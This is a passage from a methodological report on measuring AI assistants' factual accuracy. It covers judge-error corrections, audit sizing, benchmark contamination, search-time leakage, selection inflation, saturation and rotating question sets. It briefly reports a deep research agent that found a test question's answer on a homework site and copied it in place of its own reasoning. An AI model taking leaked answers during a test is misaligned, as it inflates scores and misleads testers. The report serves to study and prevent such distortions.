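| Rogan-Gladen, separate audits | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result far worse, and its interval still excluded zero. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. On mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates didn't differ clearly between them. The shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points, while PPI++ gave it a lead of 0.9 points.

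Fiedler recommends that testers report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each assistant, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when these rates are low or differ between assistants. Estimating them takes human grades for every assistant, so a shared audit saves less human grading than it was meant to.

The regression method in *Beyond Consensus*, the study of feedback on school programming exercises, also applies the same error rates to every assistant, but it uses many judges at once. Each of 14 models judged the feedback from all 14, which gave 196 pass rates. The method assumes that every pass rate follows the equation at the start of this section, with one accuracy for each feedback writer and one sensitivity and specificity for each judge. It then estimates the 42 values that best fit the pass rates and the human grades available for some of the writers.

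Reducing the largest error to 1.2 points took human grades for five writers, or about 200 hours of work. AICET reports that the method beat every voting rule even with grades for a single writer. But people graded only six writers in total, and those writers' true accuracies were all between 86.5% and 95.4%. Guessing each writer's accuracy from the average of the other five would have been off by at most seven points, less than the 14.8-point error from majority voting. The researchers call the assumption of stable error rates a strong one and tested it on only this task.

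A judge's error rates can also differ between topics, and Norman and colleagues found that a judge that does well on one set may do badly on another. If half of the judged answers are about law but the audit covers mostly history, the correction will be right mainly for history. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate, and extends the method to judges that perform unevenly across the set.

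It is easy to overlook when a judge's error rates were measured on one kind of data and applied to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured the model's error rates on comparisons involving AI reviewers, then applied them to pairs of human reviewers. They describe the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

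### Problems with the audit itself

All of these methods need an audit sample that is random or whose selection probabilities the tester knows. Testers are often tempted to audit more of the answers that the judge failed. In the example, failures make up only 30% of the judged answers. If people check 125 passes and 125 failures and the tester treats them as a random sample, prediction-powered inference gives 65% and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 71%. The true figure is 60%, so the Rogan-Gladen result is slightly worse than the uncorrected score of 70%.

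The tester can fix this by weighting the results by the shares of answers the judge passed and failed. About 83% of the passes and 8% of the failures are correct, so the accuracy is (0.696 × 83%) + (0.304 × 8%), or 60%. Weighting can't fix an audit that covers only failures, because such an audit contains no information about wrong answers that the judge passed. A tester who uses earlier human grades to choose which answers to grade next also needs special methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most corrections assume the choice doesn't depend on earlier grades.

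The Rogan-Gladen correction is especially fragile when errors are rare. If an assistant is wrong 1% of the time, the example judge marks 4.7% of its answers as wrong, and most of those answers are right. If the judge wrongly fails 4% of right answers but we estimate 3%, the corrected error rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, and warns that error rates estimated from a sample chosen for convenience can distort the correction.

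If a judge flags no defects, no formula can recover how many it missed. This happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents handling transactions. For batches with some flags, the paper estimates that a reported defect rate of 10% means a true rate of 29–56%. It treats this range as only a rough guide because the researchers measured the judge's sensitivity for each type of defect, while the judge flagged single turns of a conversation. A tester who measures a judge's sensitivity on whole answers and uses it to correct scores for individual claims would make the same kind of mistake.

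An audit is also less informative when its questions are related. If 250 audited answers cover 50 facts, each asked in five wordings, and results for the same fact have a correlation of 0.5, the sample provides only as much information as 250/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 83, independent answers. The standard error from human grades alone rises from 3.1 points to 5.4. The tester can account for this by resampling whole groups of related answers when computing the interval, as the study of AI reviewers did with whole papers.

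Mistaken human grades are the hardest problem to detect. If people accept a tenth of the wrong answers in the example, the estimate moves to 64%, and a larger audit only narrows the interval around that wrong figure. As the comparisons with human audits showed, people miss some errors that models catch, so having a second person grade some of the answers may help more than adding new answers.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a way to combine several imperfect graders when no trusted human grades are available. The method assumes that the graders' errors are independent once it accounts for factors such as item difficulty. Language models often make the same mistakes, so this assumption is doubtful for a panel of AI judges. The paper recommends correcting with human grades instead when a tester can get reliable ones.

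### Choosing the size and strata

The size of the audit depends on the precision the tester needs. With far more judged answers than audited ones, a 95% interval of plus or minus *w* requires about:

*m* = 3.84 × *a*(1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*²) / *w*²

For an assistant that is right 60% of the time, this gives:

| 95% interval | Human grades alone | With the example judge | With a judge of 98% sensitivity and specificity |
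|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 369 | 187 | 30 |
| ±3 points | 1,024 | 518 | 83 |
| ±2 points | 2,305 | 1,166 | 188 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, that the number of human grades falls by about *r*², and provides software for planning a sample. The tester won't know *r* in advance but can estimate it from a small pilot.

The smallest figures in the table are too optimistic. If a judge is right 98% of the time, a sample of 30 answers has a 55% chance of containing none of its mistakes. The audit would then appear to add no uncertainty, and the tester couldn't tell this judge from one that is right 95% of the time. Auditing at least a couple of hundred answers is safer. Gao and colleagues offer a test for small samples that doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, but it does need assumptions about symmetry.

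In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Chatbot Arena, the average intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. The paper also gives an example in which about 200 audited answers are enough for an interval ten points wide. In that example, the judge passes 30% of all answers and also 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected accuracy is zero, and the method cuts off the half of the interval below zero.

Randomly sampling the judge's passes and failures separately is a simple way to match the precision of PPI++. In the main example, auditing 174 passes and 76 failures, in proportion to their shares of all judged answers, gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The best split, about 191 passes and 59 failures, barely reduces the error, and an equal split raises it to 2.5 points.

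Checking extra answers that the judge failed is more useful when the assistant is usually right. If the assistant is 95% accurate, the example judge fails only 7% of its answers, but just over half of those failed answers are correct. Raising the number of failed answers in a 250-answer audit from 18 to about 60 would reduce the standard error from 1.2 points to 1.0.

The tester can also stratify the sample by topic or language. For an overall score alone, a sample that matches each group's share of use is usually enough. A separate score for each topic requires a nearly full-size audit per topic, so scoring five topics at ±5 points would take about 900 human grades with the example judge, assuming it is equally good at all five.

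## What goes wrong when the same questions are reused?

Correcting the judge's mistakes gives a tester a sound score for one set of questions. Most testers then want to reuse those questions, because new ones take a lot of work to write and check, and scores on the same questions are easy to compare. A set reused unchanged is called a *static probe set*. An assistant's score on it can rise without the assistant becoming more accurate, or stay flat while the assistant improves.

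### Learning a fact or learning a test item

An assistant can answer a reused question correctly because it has memorized the test item, without knowing more about the subject. For example, an assistant that has learned from match reports that Wout Weghorst scored against Argentina can answer SimpleQA's question about the goal. It can probably also say who took the match into extra time, since that was Weghorst too. Another assistant may have learned only the wording of the SimpleQA question and the name that goes with it. Both answers are marked correct, but memorizing the test item doesn't help the second assistant answer other questions about the match.

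Even real knowledge can distort a score if the assistant gained it because of the test. Suppose 1,000 probes represent a million facts that people might ask about, and an assistant knows half of each. If its developer teaches it 100 of the tested facts it was missing, its score rises from 50% to 60%, but its knowledge of the million facts rises only to 50.01%. The score is a fair estimate only if the tested facts were no more likely than the others to appear in training.

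The same thing can happen when an assistant looks facts up. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before it published its fact checks and again afterwards. Reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok. The charity's results for the first five months, published in August, list 39 major errors, 33 from before the fact checks appeared and six from after.

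Some chatbots corrected themselves by citing the new fact checks. Every model that had accepted a fake photo of a Ryanair cabin window got it right the second time. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected themselves about an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, but two other Gemini models still called it real. Grok also withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

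These corrections are improvements, because anyone who asked about the Ryanair photo afterwards got a true answer. But a correct answer at that point shows only that the chatbot can find and use a published fact check. It says little about how the chatbot will handle the next fake photo before anyone has checked it. A tester who asked the same 33 questions every month could see steady progress even if the chatbots were still as easy to fool.

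The companies' objections raise the same issue. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims when the company retested them. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact checks were already online, so the retest can't show what the website would have answered before the fact checks appeared. OpenAI also objected to testing through the API, and said Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Both are fair reasons not to treat the 39 errors as a measure of the consumer products.

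### How test questions get into training data

Test questions can end up in training data without anyone cheating. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Developers collect text from much of the web, and people quickly copy new test sets into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A model may also learn the questions if its developer trains it on the output of another model that was exposed to them.

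Developers often delete passages from their training data that share long runs of words with a known test, but this misses reworded and translated copies. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, scored about as well as GPT-4 on leaked tests. It also cites evidence of contamination in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

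Estimates of how much test material models have seen vary widely, and many concern old models. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, a check of GPT-3 in 2020 flagged more than 90% of the examples in some test sets, while a check of Llama 2 in 2023 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. Overlap alone doesn't prove that a score is too high. The training data may contain the article a question is about but not the question itself, in which case the model has only had a chance to learn the fact.

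Keeping questions private avoids most of these routes but makes the results harder for outsiders to verify. As a compromise, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose that testers publish the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading each question, instead of the question itself. Other researchers could convert these numbers for their own models and get answers, but in theory couldn't train on them. This wouldn't work for testing a chat product, because its users can't enter such numbers.

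### Looking for signs of memorization

Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they look for evidence in the model's answers. One way is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and see whether the score drops. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school math problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They hired people to write 1,250 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

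To make the two sets equally hard, the researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and a new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which couldn't have memorized GSM8k because their training data predated it, did about equally well on both sets.

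The first version of the paper, from May 2024, reported that accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems. The November revision lowered the largest drop to 8%, though Al-Lawati and colleagues still cited 13% in 2026. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-3 lost almost ten points in the original results but still solved more than 68% of problems it could not have seen. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorized those problems. But this relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation between models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions probably aren't the full explanation.

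A comparison like this can miss a small effect. The new problems seem to have been slightly easier, which could hide a point or two of inflation. Factual questions are also harder to match for difficulty than arithmetic problems. A model's chance of knowing a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in its training data, and a tester can't easily measure that. New questions about recent events would be harder for a model without search because the events happened after its training, and the drop in score would look like evidence that it had memorized the original set. A tester should write the new questions about facts as old and as obscure as those in the original set.

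Another way to check whether a model has seen a test item is to hide part of the item and ask the model to fill it in. Islam and colleagues did this in 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They took multiple-choice questions with short options, hid one of the wrong options, and asked the model to guess it from the question and the options before it. The question determines the right answer but usually not the exact wording of a wrong one, so a model that reproduces that wording has probably seen the item before.

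All three models guessed the hidden answer option far more often on three existing test sets than on the new questions Islam and colleagues generated. So leading models may still remember test items, even though those of 2024 showed little sign of doing so on GSM8k. Roig cites earlier guessing rates of 52–57% on contaminated parts of MMLU.

But some options are easy to guess. If the visible options are 10%, 20% and 30%, anyone might guess that the next is 40%. Islam and colleagues suspect that patterns like this explain why the models sometimes succeeded on new questions. The older sets may have had more of these patterns. The method can also miss contamination, since a model that learned a paraphrase, or only the question and its right answer, may be unable to reproduce a wrong option. And a high guessing rate doesn't show how much contamination has raised the score, because the model may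 have been able to answer the remembered questions anyway.

SimpleQA questions have no answer options to hide, but a tester could remove an unusual detail from a question and ask the model to fill it in. In the question about the Dutch goal, the tester might remove "open-play". A model that supplies the word has either seen the question or worked out that the penalty shoot-out would make the question ambiguous without it.

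### When the assistant can search for the answers

An assistant with web access may find the test questions and their answers online during the test, even if it hasn't memorized them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. This open system carries out many searches before answering and records every page it visits. In one case, it was working through a clinical problem when it found the same question and its answer on Chegg, a homework site. It dropped its own reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

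The researchers distinguish three degrees of leakage: the search results merely list a site that hosts test questions, the system opens a page with the question or its source passage, or it opens a page that also gives the answer. Only the third consistently helped the system. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard exam questions, the system was right on 74% of the 23 questions whose answers it found, compared with 41% of all questions.

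Answers leaked most often from old question sets. The system found answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and to between 1% and 8% of those in the other sets. These figures are probably somewhat low, because the AI judge that looked for leaked answers caught only 83% of the cases people found in one set.

Search raised the system's accuracy on MedMCQA from 72% to 87%, and most of this gain was probably legitimate. Accuracy with search was still 85% when the questions with leaked answers were left out. The system answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly. If it would have answered only 72% of them correctly without the leak, the leak added about five of the 15 points.

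Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems too high, because the system found the answers to only three of those questions, which could have added at most two percentage points. The 4% matches the gap between the system's score on all 149 questions and its score on those where no suspicious site appeared in the search results, but the questions in that second group may have been harder.

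The researchers also tested three commercial systems on 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam:

| System | Opened a page with the question and answer | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 97% | 99% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | Not tested | 87% |

Gemini opened pages with the answers to 60 of the questions, but it got only two more right than it did without search, because it could already answer nearly all of them. Opening such pages could raise the score much more on a set like SimpleQA, where models get many questions wrong without search and the answers are available online.

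Valyu appears to search selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, instead of the whole web. This protected it from leakage on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Finding the original study defeats the purpose of a test of medical reasoning, but a user with a medical question would want the assistant to find it. For a test of factual accuracy, the problem is a page that exists only because of the test, such as a copy of the answer key.

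A tester can block known copies of the test, but a list of blocked sites won't cover every forum and homework site. Checking which pages the assistant opened is more thorough. In one coding test, Artificial Analysis scans the record of each attempt and scores it zero if the model looked up the solution. But outsiders usually see only a commercial research system's final answer and a list of pages, not the searches that led to them. Wang and colleagues recommend replacing the open web with an isolated collection of documents. This would be fairer, but it would no longer test the search engine that people use.

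### Choosing a version by its score

A score can be inflated even if no questions or answers leak. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an assistant, each of which would get 60% of all possible questions right. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance moves each score by about 1.5 points. If the versions' results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. The developer releases that version and reports 63%, but it will get about 60% on fresh questions.

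Versions of one assistant tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation from keeping the version with the best score. If the correlation between their results is 0.7, the expected gain is about 1.6 points instead of 2.9. With only 250 probes, either figure would double. A developer who tries 20 system prompts on a single model and keeps the one that scores best on a static set inflates the score in the same way. Repeating this with each update can add to the inflation, because each new version starts from one whose score on these questions was already raised by chance.

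Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer only needs to see the score. A developer can avoid it by using one set of questions to choose between versions and reporting the result on another set that played no part in the choice.

The nearest evidence comes from GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues also tested some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard that used GSM8k, and many did substantially worse on the new problems. The researchers see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. But these developers may also have trained on GSM8k or similar problems, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from selection.

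### Comparing public and private questions

A tester who publishes some questions and keeps others private can compare an assistant's scores on the two groups. If the groups are equally hard, a higher score on the public questions suggests contamination.

The largest comparison of this kind for factual questions found almost no difference between public and private scores. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This is strong evidence that publishing the questions had not given models in general an advantage. Anyone can also run the public questions and expect a similar score, so the private results can't be dismissed as the product of an unusual hidden set.

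However, the comparison doesn't show what happens after questions have been online for a year. For version 1.1, the company removed the 600 questions it had published with the original set in November 2025, so the public questions in the comparison had apparently only just come out. Most of the 86 models had probably finished training before anyone could download them. The comparison may be most useful as a baseline. The two groups were equally hard at launch, so if models trained in 2027 do better on the public group than on the other, contamination will be a likely explanation.

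An average over 86 models can also hide a few exceptions. If the standard deviation of the models' scores is 30 points, a correlation of 0.991 allows a typical difference of about four points between a model's two scores. Some of that difference would be due to chance, but one contaminated model could gain several points without noticeably changing the correlation or the average.

Some kinds of inflation raise both scores equally. A developer who chooses versions by their overall AA-Omniscience score will tend to pick one that was lucky on both groups of questions. Training on many questions of the same style could also raise both scores. So could a leak of the private questions, which testers have to send to a company's servers every time they test a closed model. Zhang and colleagues judged that companies typically don't train on such data, but still kept a few GSM1k problems in reserve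 in case they did.

The comparison also doesn't measure leakage through search, because the models answer AA-Omniscience from memory. An assistant that can search might find the published answers on the day they appear. To measure this leakage, a tester would have to repeat the comparison with search turned on.

### Outdated and faulty reference answers

Old reference answers can make a score too low, whereas contamination makes it too high. In 2026, Full Fact rightly counted Grok's statement that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York as an error, but the statement would have been true a year earlier. An assistant tested in 2026 on a probe set with a reference answer from 2025 would fail if it named Mamdani and pass if it named his predecessor, Eric Adams.

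Outdated reference answers favor assistants with outdated information. Suppose 2% of the reference answers in a set go out of date each year, so that about 6% are wrong after three years. An assistant that searches the web and gives the currently correct answer to 95% of the questions will then score only about 89%. An assistant that matched 90% of the references when the set was written, and has not been updated since, will still score 90%, although only about 85% of its answers are still true.

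Many question sets cover fields such as law and software, where facts often change and reference answers can become outdated. Correcting the answers fixes this but makes old and new scores harder to compare. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis replaced questions and corrected errors and ambiguous wording, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

Other reference answers were wrong from the start. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for GSM8k and 6.5% for MMLU, and SimpleQA's developers estimated about 3% for theirs. A few faulty references do little harm when assistants get half the questions wrong, but they matter much more as assistants improve. This table assumes that 5% of references are wrong and that the judge fails every answer to those questions:

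| Accuracy on the sound questions | Score | Share of failures caused by faulty references |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 97% | 92.2% | 64% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

An assistant whose accuracy improves from 97% to 99% makes two-thirds fewer mistakes, but its failures on the test fall by only about a quarter. Most of the remaining failures are the tester's mistakes.

Under the same assumption, no model could legitimately score above 95%. By April 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, the reported scores of top models on GSM8k were above 95%. The 5% estimate may be a little high for the part of GSM8k used to test them, or the models may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers. But a model that gives the recorded answer to a faulty question may also have memorized that answer, so testers could use faulty questions to check for contamination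 before removing them.

Careful checking can keep faulty references rare. Experts working with Islam and colleagues checked 88 questions that leading models had missed and found only two faulty references. But those questions were new and hard, so the models still made many real mistakes.

### When every assistant scores well

A probe set is *saturated* when the best assistants get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped three tests from version 4.0 of its index. Two of them were MMLU-Pro, with a top score of 90.1%, and AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, with a top score of 96.9%.

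Saturation can reflect real progress, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from contamination. Saturation also depends on the assistant's tools. Models with search answer SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly, so the set can barely distinguish between them, but scores still vary widely among models that answer from memory.

Testers can make a saturated set look useful again by removing the easy questions. Artificial Analysis did this with version 2 of CritPt, a set of 70 physics problems. It dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts and now uses the other 40 in its index. Suppose one model solves 60 of the 70 problems and another solves 63, and both solve all 30 easy ones. Their scores are 86% and 90% on the full set, and 75% and 82.5% on the hard subset. The gap grows from about four points to 7.5, although the second model still solves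 only three more problems than the first.

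## Does rotating the questions solve the problem?

In a *rotating probe set*, the tester regularly replaces old questions with new ones. An assistant can't have memorized a question that nobody had written when its training ended, so rotation prevents the most direct kind of contamination. But it makes scores harder to compare over time, and every batch of new questions brings new mistakes in the reference answers.

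### Ways to keep questions fresh

The most common design uses questions about events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several such sets. RealTime QA adds about 30 questions a week from the news. FreshQA keeps the same 600 or so questions and updates only the answers, so the wording of its questions can still leak.

Scientific papers are another source of new questions. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate biology questions every month from papers that appeared after a model's release. They date each paper by when it entered the PubMed database, because this is closer to when it became public than the official publication date. Some findings may still have circulated earlier as preprints.

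A model without search can answer such questions only by inference or luck, so this design is better suited to assistants that look things up. *LiveNewsBench* tests this ability with fresh news questions that are hard enough to require several searches.

Private questions held by a third party can cover older facts, so they can also test a model's recall. As long as they stay private, they protect against models being trained on the test or finding its answers online.

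Another approach changes the names and numbers in existing questions. GSM-Symbolic does this with math problems by filling templates with new numbers, so a memorized answer is no longer right. Roig reports that adding irrelevant clauses to GSM-Symbolic's problems reduced models' performance by up to 65%. Changing names and numbers works less well for factual questions. New numbers don't change how a math problem is solved, but replacing Edward VI with Mary I produces a question about a different fact, which may be easier or harder. Rewording a question keeps the fact the same, so a memorized answer still works, and Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that rewording tends to make questions easier and less useful.

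OKBench generates questions on demand. A program collects news articles from the past 24 hours, and GPT-4.1 writes multiple-choice questions about them, then discards any that are vague, lack a clear date or refer to "the article". Producing 2,350 questions on March 22, 2025 cost about $4.21. Anyone can run the program, and each run gives different questions, so every set has a signature that records the model, its settings, the date and time, and a random code. Two scores are directly comparable only if they come from sets with the same signature.

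A question based on a new article can still be about an old fact. For this reason, human reviewers rejected an OKBench question about when the boxer George Foreman was born. *An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge* describes a stricter method that builds questions only from changes in a database of facts and runs a query to confirm that each question has a single answer.

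Roig's system, RIKER, fills a database with made-up people, companies and contracts, then uses templates to write documents from it. If the documents are leases, a question might ask for the total monthly rent from all of one landlord's properties. The answer comes from the database, so the test needs no human annotators or AI judge. Running RIKER with a new random seed produces different names and amounts, so the old answers no longer work. RIKER also keeps the documents consistent, so that an employee doesn't have different managers in different files.

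Some of RIKER's questions are about things that aren't in its documents. Roig found that models that are good at finding facts in the documents may still make up missing ones. But RIKER is set in an invented world, so it can't measure an assistant's knowledge of the real one. Roig presents success on RIKER as necessary for handling real documents, but not sufficient.

### New claims that repeat old facts

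*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) measured how much new questions reduce contamination in fact-checking. It compared 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a static set that ends in October 2020, with 901 claims that fact-checkers published between October and December 2025. The new claims were published after the training cutoffs of the four GPT and Gemini models in the study. The cutoffs of the other two models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, are unknown.

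Each model wrote a fact-check of every claim from memory, and the researchers measured how closely the model's evidence matched the evidence in the human fact-check. Every model's match was weaker for the new claims. On one measure, GPT-5.2's average fell from 65% to 54%. The researchers' threshold for potential contamination on that measure was 60%. But 17% of the new claims met the thresholds on all three measures for GPT-5.2, and 29% did for Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

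Many of the new claims were about old facts. One, from December 2025, was that an English town had canceled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. This happened in Scarborough in 2022. Other claims were about supposed recent events, but a model could assess them by combining older facts. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. He was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, which makes the claim doubtful.

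Leaked fact-checks can't explain most of this overlap. GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, two years before the new claims, but 23% of those claims still passed all three thresholds.

The researchers then had the models check the new claims with web search. All six were more accurate on the contaminated claims, by 5 to 11 percentage points, though for two models the gap could be due to chance. On the paper's main measure, Gemini 3.0 Flash came first on its contaminated claims, while GPT-5.2 came first on the rest.

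The effect on a model's overall score was much smaller. Qwen3.5 was right on 74.6% of its contaminated claims and 63.7% of the others, or about 66.9% of the whole set. The contaminated claims therefore raised its score by about three points, and the other models' scores by one to two and a half. Contamination may not explain all of this increase, because well-documented old events could be easier to check for other reasons.

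He and colleagues also use "contaminated" broadly, to mean that the model had already learned the relevant evidence, not that it had seen the test. This kind of contamination matters when testing whether an assistant can research a breaking story, but not when testing whether it gives people true answers.

### Detecting a change with new or repeated questions

Suppose an assistant's error rate rises from 10% to 13% after an update, and each test has 500 questions. To see whether chance could explain the rise, a tester can calculate *z*, the size of the change divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

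If the two tests use different questions:

*z* = (0.13 − 0.10) / √(0.10 × 0.90/500 + 0.13 × 0.87/500) = 0.03/0.020 = 1.5

Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time even if the assistant hadn't changed. The calculation also assumes the two sets are equally hard. If the new set is harder, the assistant may not have become worse.

Now suppose the tester asks the same 500 questions both times and gets these results:

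| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 430 | 20 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 45 |

The error rates are again 10% and 13%. But 475 questions had the same result both times, so only the other 25 provide evidence of a change. If the update had made no difference, about half of those would have gone each way. Instead, 20 answers became wrong and 5 became right:

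*z* = (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3

A split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The tester would need about 2,000 questions in each set to get the same *z* from different questions.

Repeating questions helps because an assistant tends to get the same ones right each time. If 60 answers changed from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, the error rates would be the same, but *z* would be only 1.5, no higher than with two different sets of questions.

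The tester has to save the verdict on every question to make this comparison. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of four series of open chat models, kept only total scores for its published results, so it couldn't compare releases question by question.

Reusing the same questions gives a more precise comparison between versions of an assistant, but contamination can bias it. Suppose an assistant gets 50 questions wrong, and an update causes 15 new errors. If the updated assistant had also memorized the answers to 15 questions it used to get wrong, the total would stay at 50 and the tester would see no change. A good rotation scheme therefore replaces only some of the questions at a time.

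### Linking one version to the next

*Anchor questions* stay in the set when others change. Because they are the same in both versions of the test, they can show whether a change in score comes from the assistant or from the difficulty of the test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes this method, long used in educational testing, for comparing language models across changing test sets.

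The calculation usually relies on *item response theory*, which places assistants and questions on a single scale. In its simplest form, called the Rasch model, each assistant has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An assistant has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and to 88% if two units higher. More complex versions of the model also account for how well each question distinguishes strong assistants from weak ones.

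Suppose all the questions in the old version have a difficulty of 0, and an assistant gets 73% of them right, so its ability is 1. The new version keeps 100 of these questions as anchors and adds 400 new ones. The assistant again gets 73% of the anchors right, but only 50% of the new questions. Its ability is still 1, and the new questions have a difficulty of about 1. Its overall score drops from 73% to 55% because the new version is harder.

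In practice, testers estimate question difficulty from many models, because a single assistant's score on 100 anchor questions has a standard error of more than four points, and that assistant may be unusually bad at the new topics. They can also link two versions of the test without anchors by running the same unchanged models on both.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a panel of models to set the difficulty of its anchors. The paper acknowledges that newer models may be stronger than any in the panel. If an assistant gets almost every anchor right, the anchors reveal little about its ability. The paper's solution is to generate harder questions near the new model's level and place them on the same scale.

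Anchors are also the questions most likely to leak, because testers use them the longest and send them to the most companies. Suppose the assistant in the example has memorized some of them and now gets 83% right instead of 73%. The model's estimate of the assistant's ability would rise from 1 to about 1.6, even though the assistant is no better at other questions. If many assistants have memorized the anchors, the new questions will also seem harder than they are.

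Replacing a few anchor questions in each version limits the damage, but the tester can then compare distant versions only through a chain of links. If each link has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, a chain of four has a standard error of 3 points.

A different kind of anchor can detect changes in the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes keeping a fixed set of items with human grades and having the judge periodically regrade them. If its grades change, the judge must have changed, since the items haven't. These anchors can be saved replies, so the tester never has to send them to the assistant under test. The check is worth making even when a change of judge seems minor. Artificial Analysis's August 2026 grading update barely moved most models' overall scores but raised one by 2.7 points.

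### How AA-Omniscience's scores fell

The choice of questions affects scores on AA-Omniscience, which are calculated by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. When Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000 for version 1.1, most models' scores fell. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to the removal of saturated questions and says it doesn't mean the models got worse.

A simplified example shows how much removing easy questions can lower a model's score, even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and 1,800 incorrectly, and abstains on 600. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, is 30. The tester then removes 2,000 easy questions, of which the model had answered 1,950 correctly and 50 incorrectly. On the remaining 4,000 questions, it has 1,650 right answers and 1,750 wrong ones, so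 its net score is −2.5.

Comparing a model's old score with a newer model's score on version 1.1 could badly underestimate the progress between them. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by publishing old and new scores for the same models side by side. Once a company withdraws a model, testers can't run it on new questions, so they should run the same models on both versions of the question set before retiring the old one.

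### Mistakes in new questions

Questions in a rotating set are always new, so they haven't had the years of scrutiny that an old set has. Reviewers of OKBench judged 92% of a sample of 200 questions to be clear and unambiguous. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 190 of its 2,350 questions are unclear or ambiguous.

Four other reviewers each compared 25 of OKBench's answers with the source articles and found no mistakes. Even if no two reviewers checked the same answer, a sample of 100 is small enough that up to about 3% of the answers could be wrong. The reviewers also checked only whether each answer matched the article, so if the article had the wrong figure, the reference answer would too.

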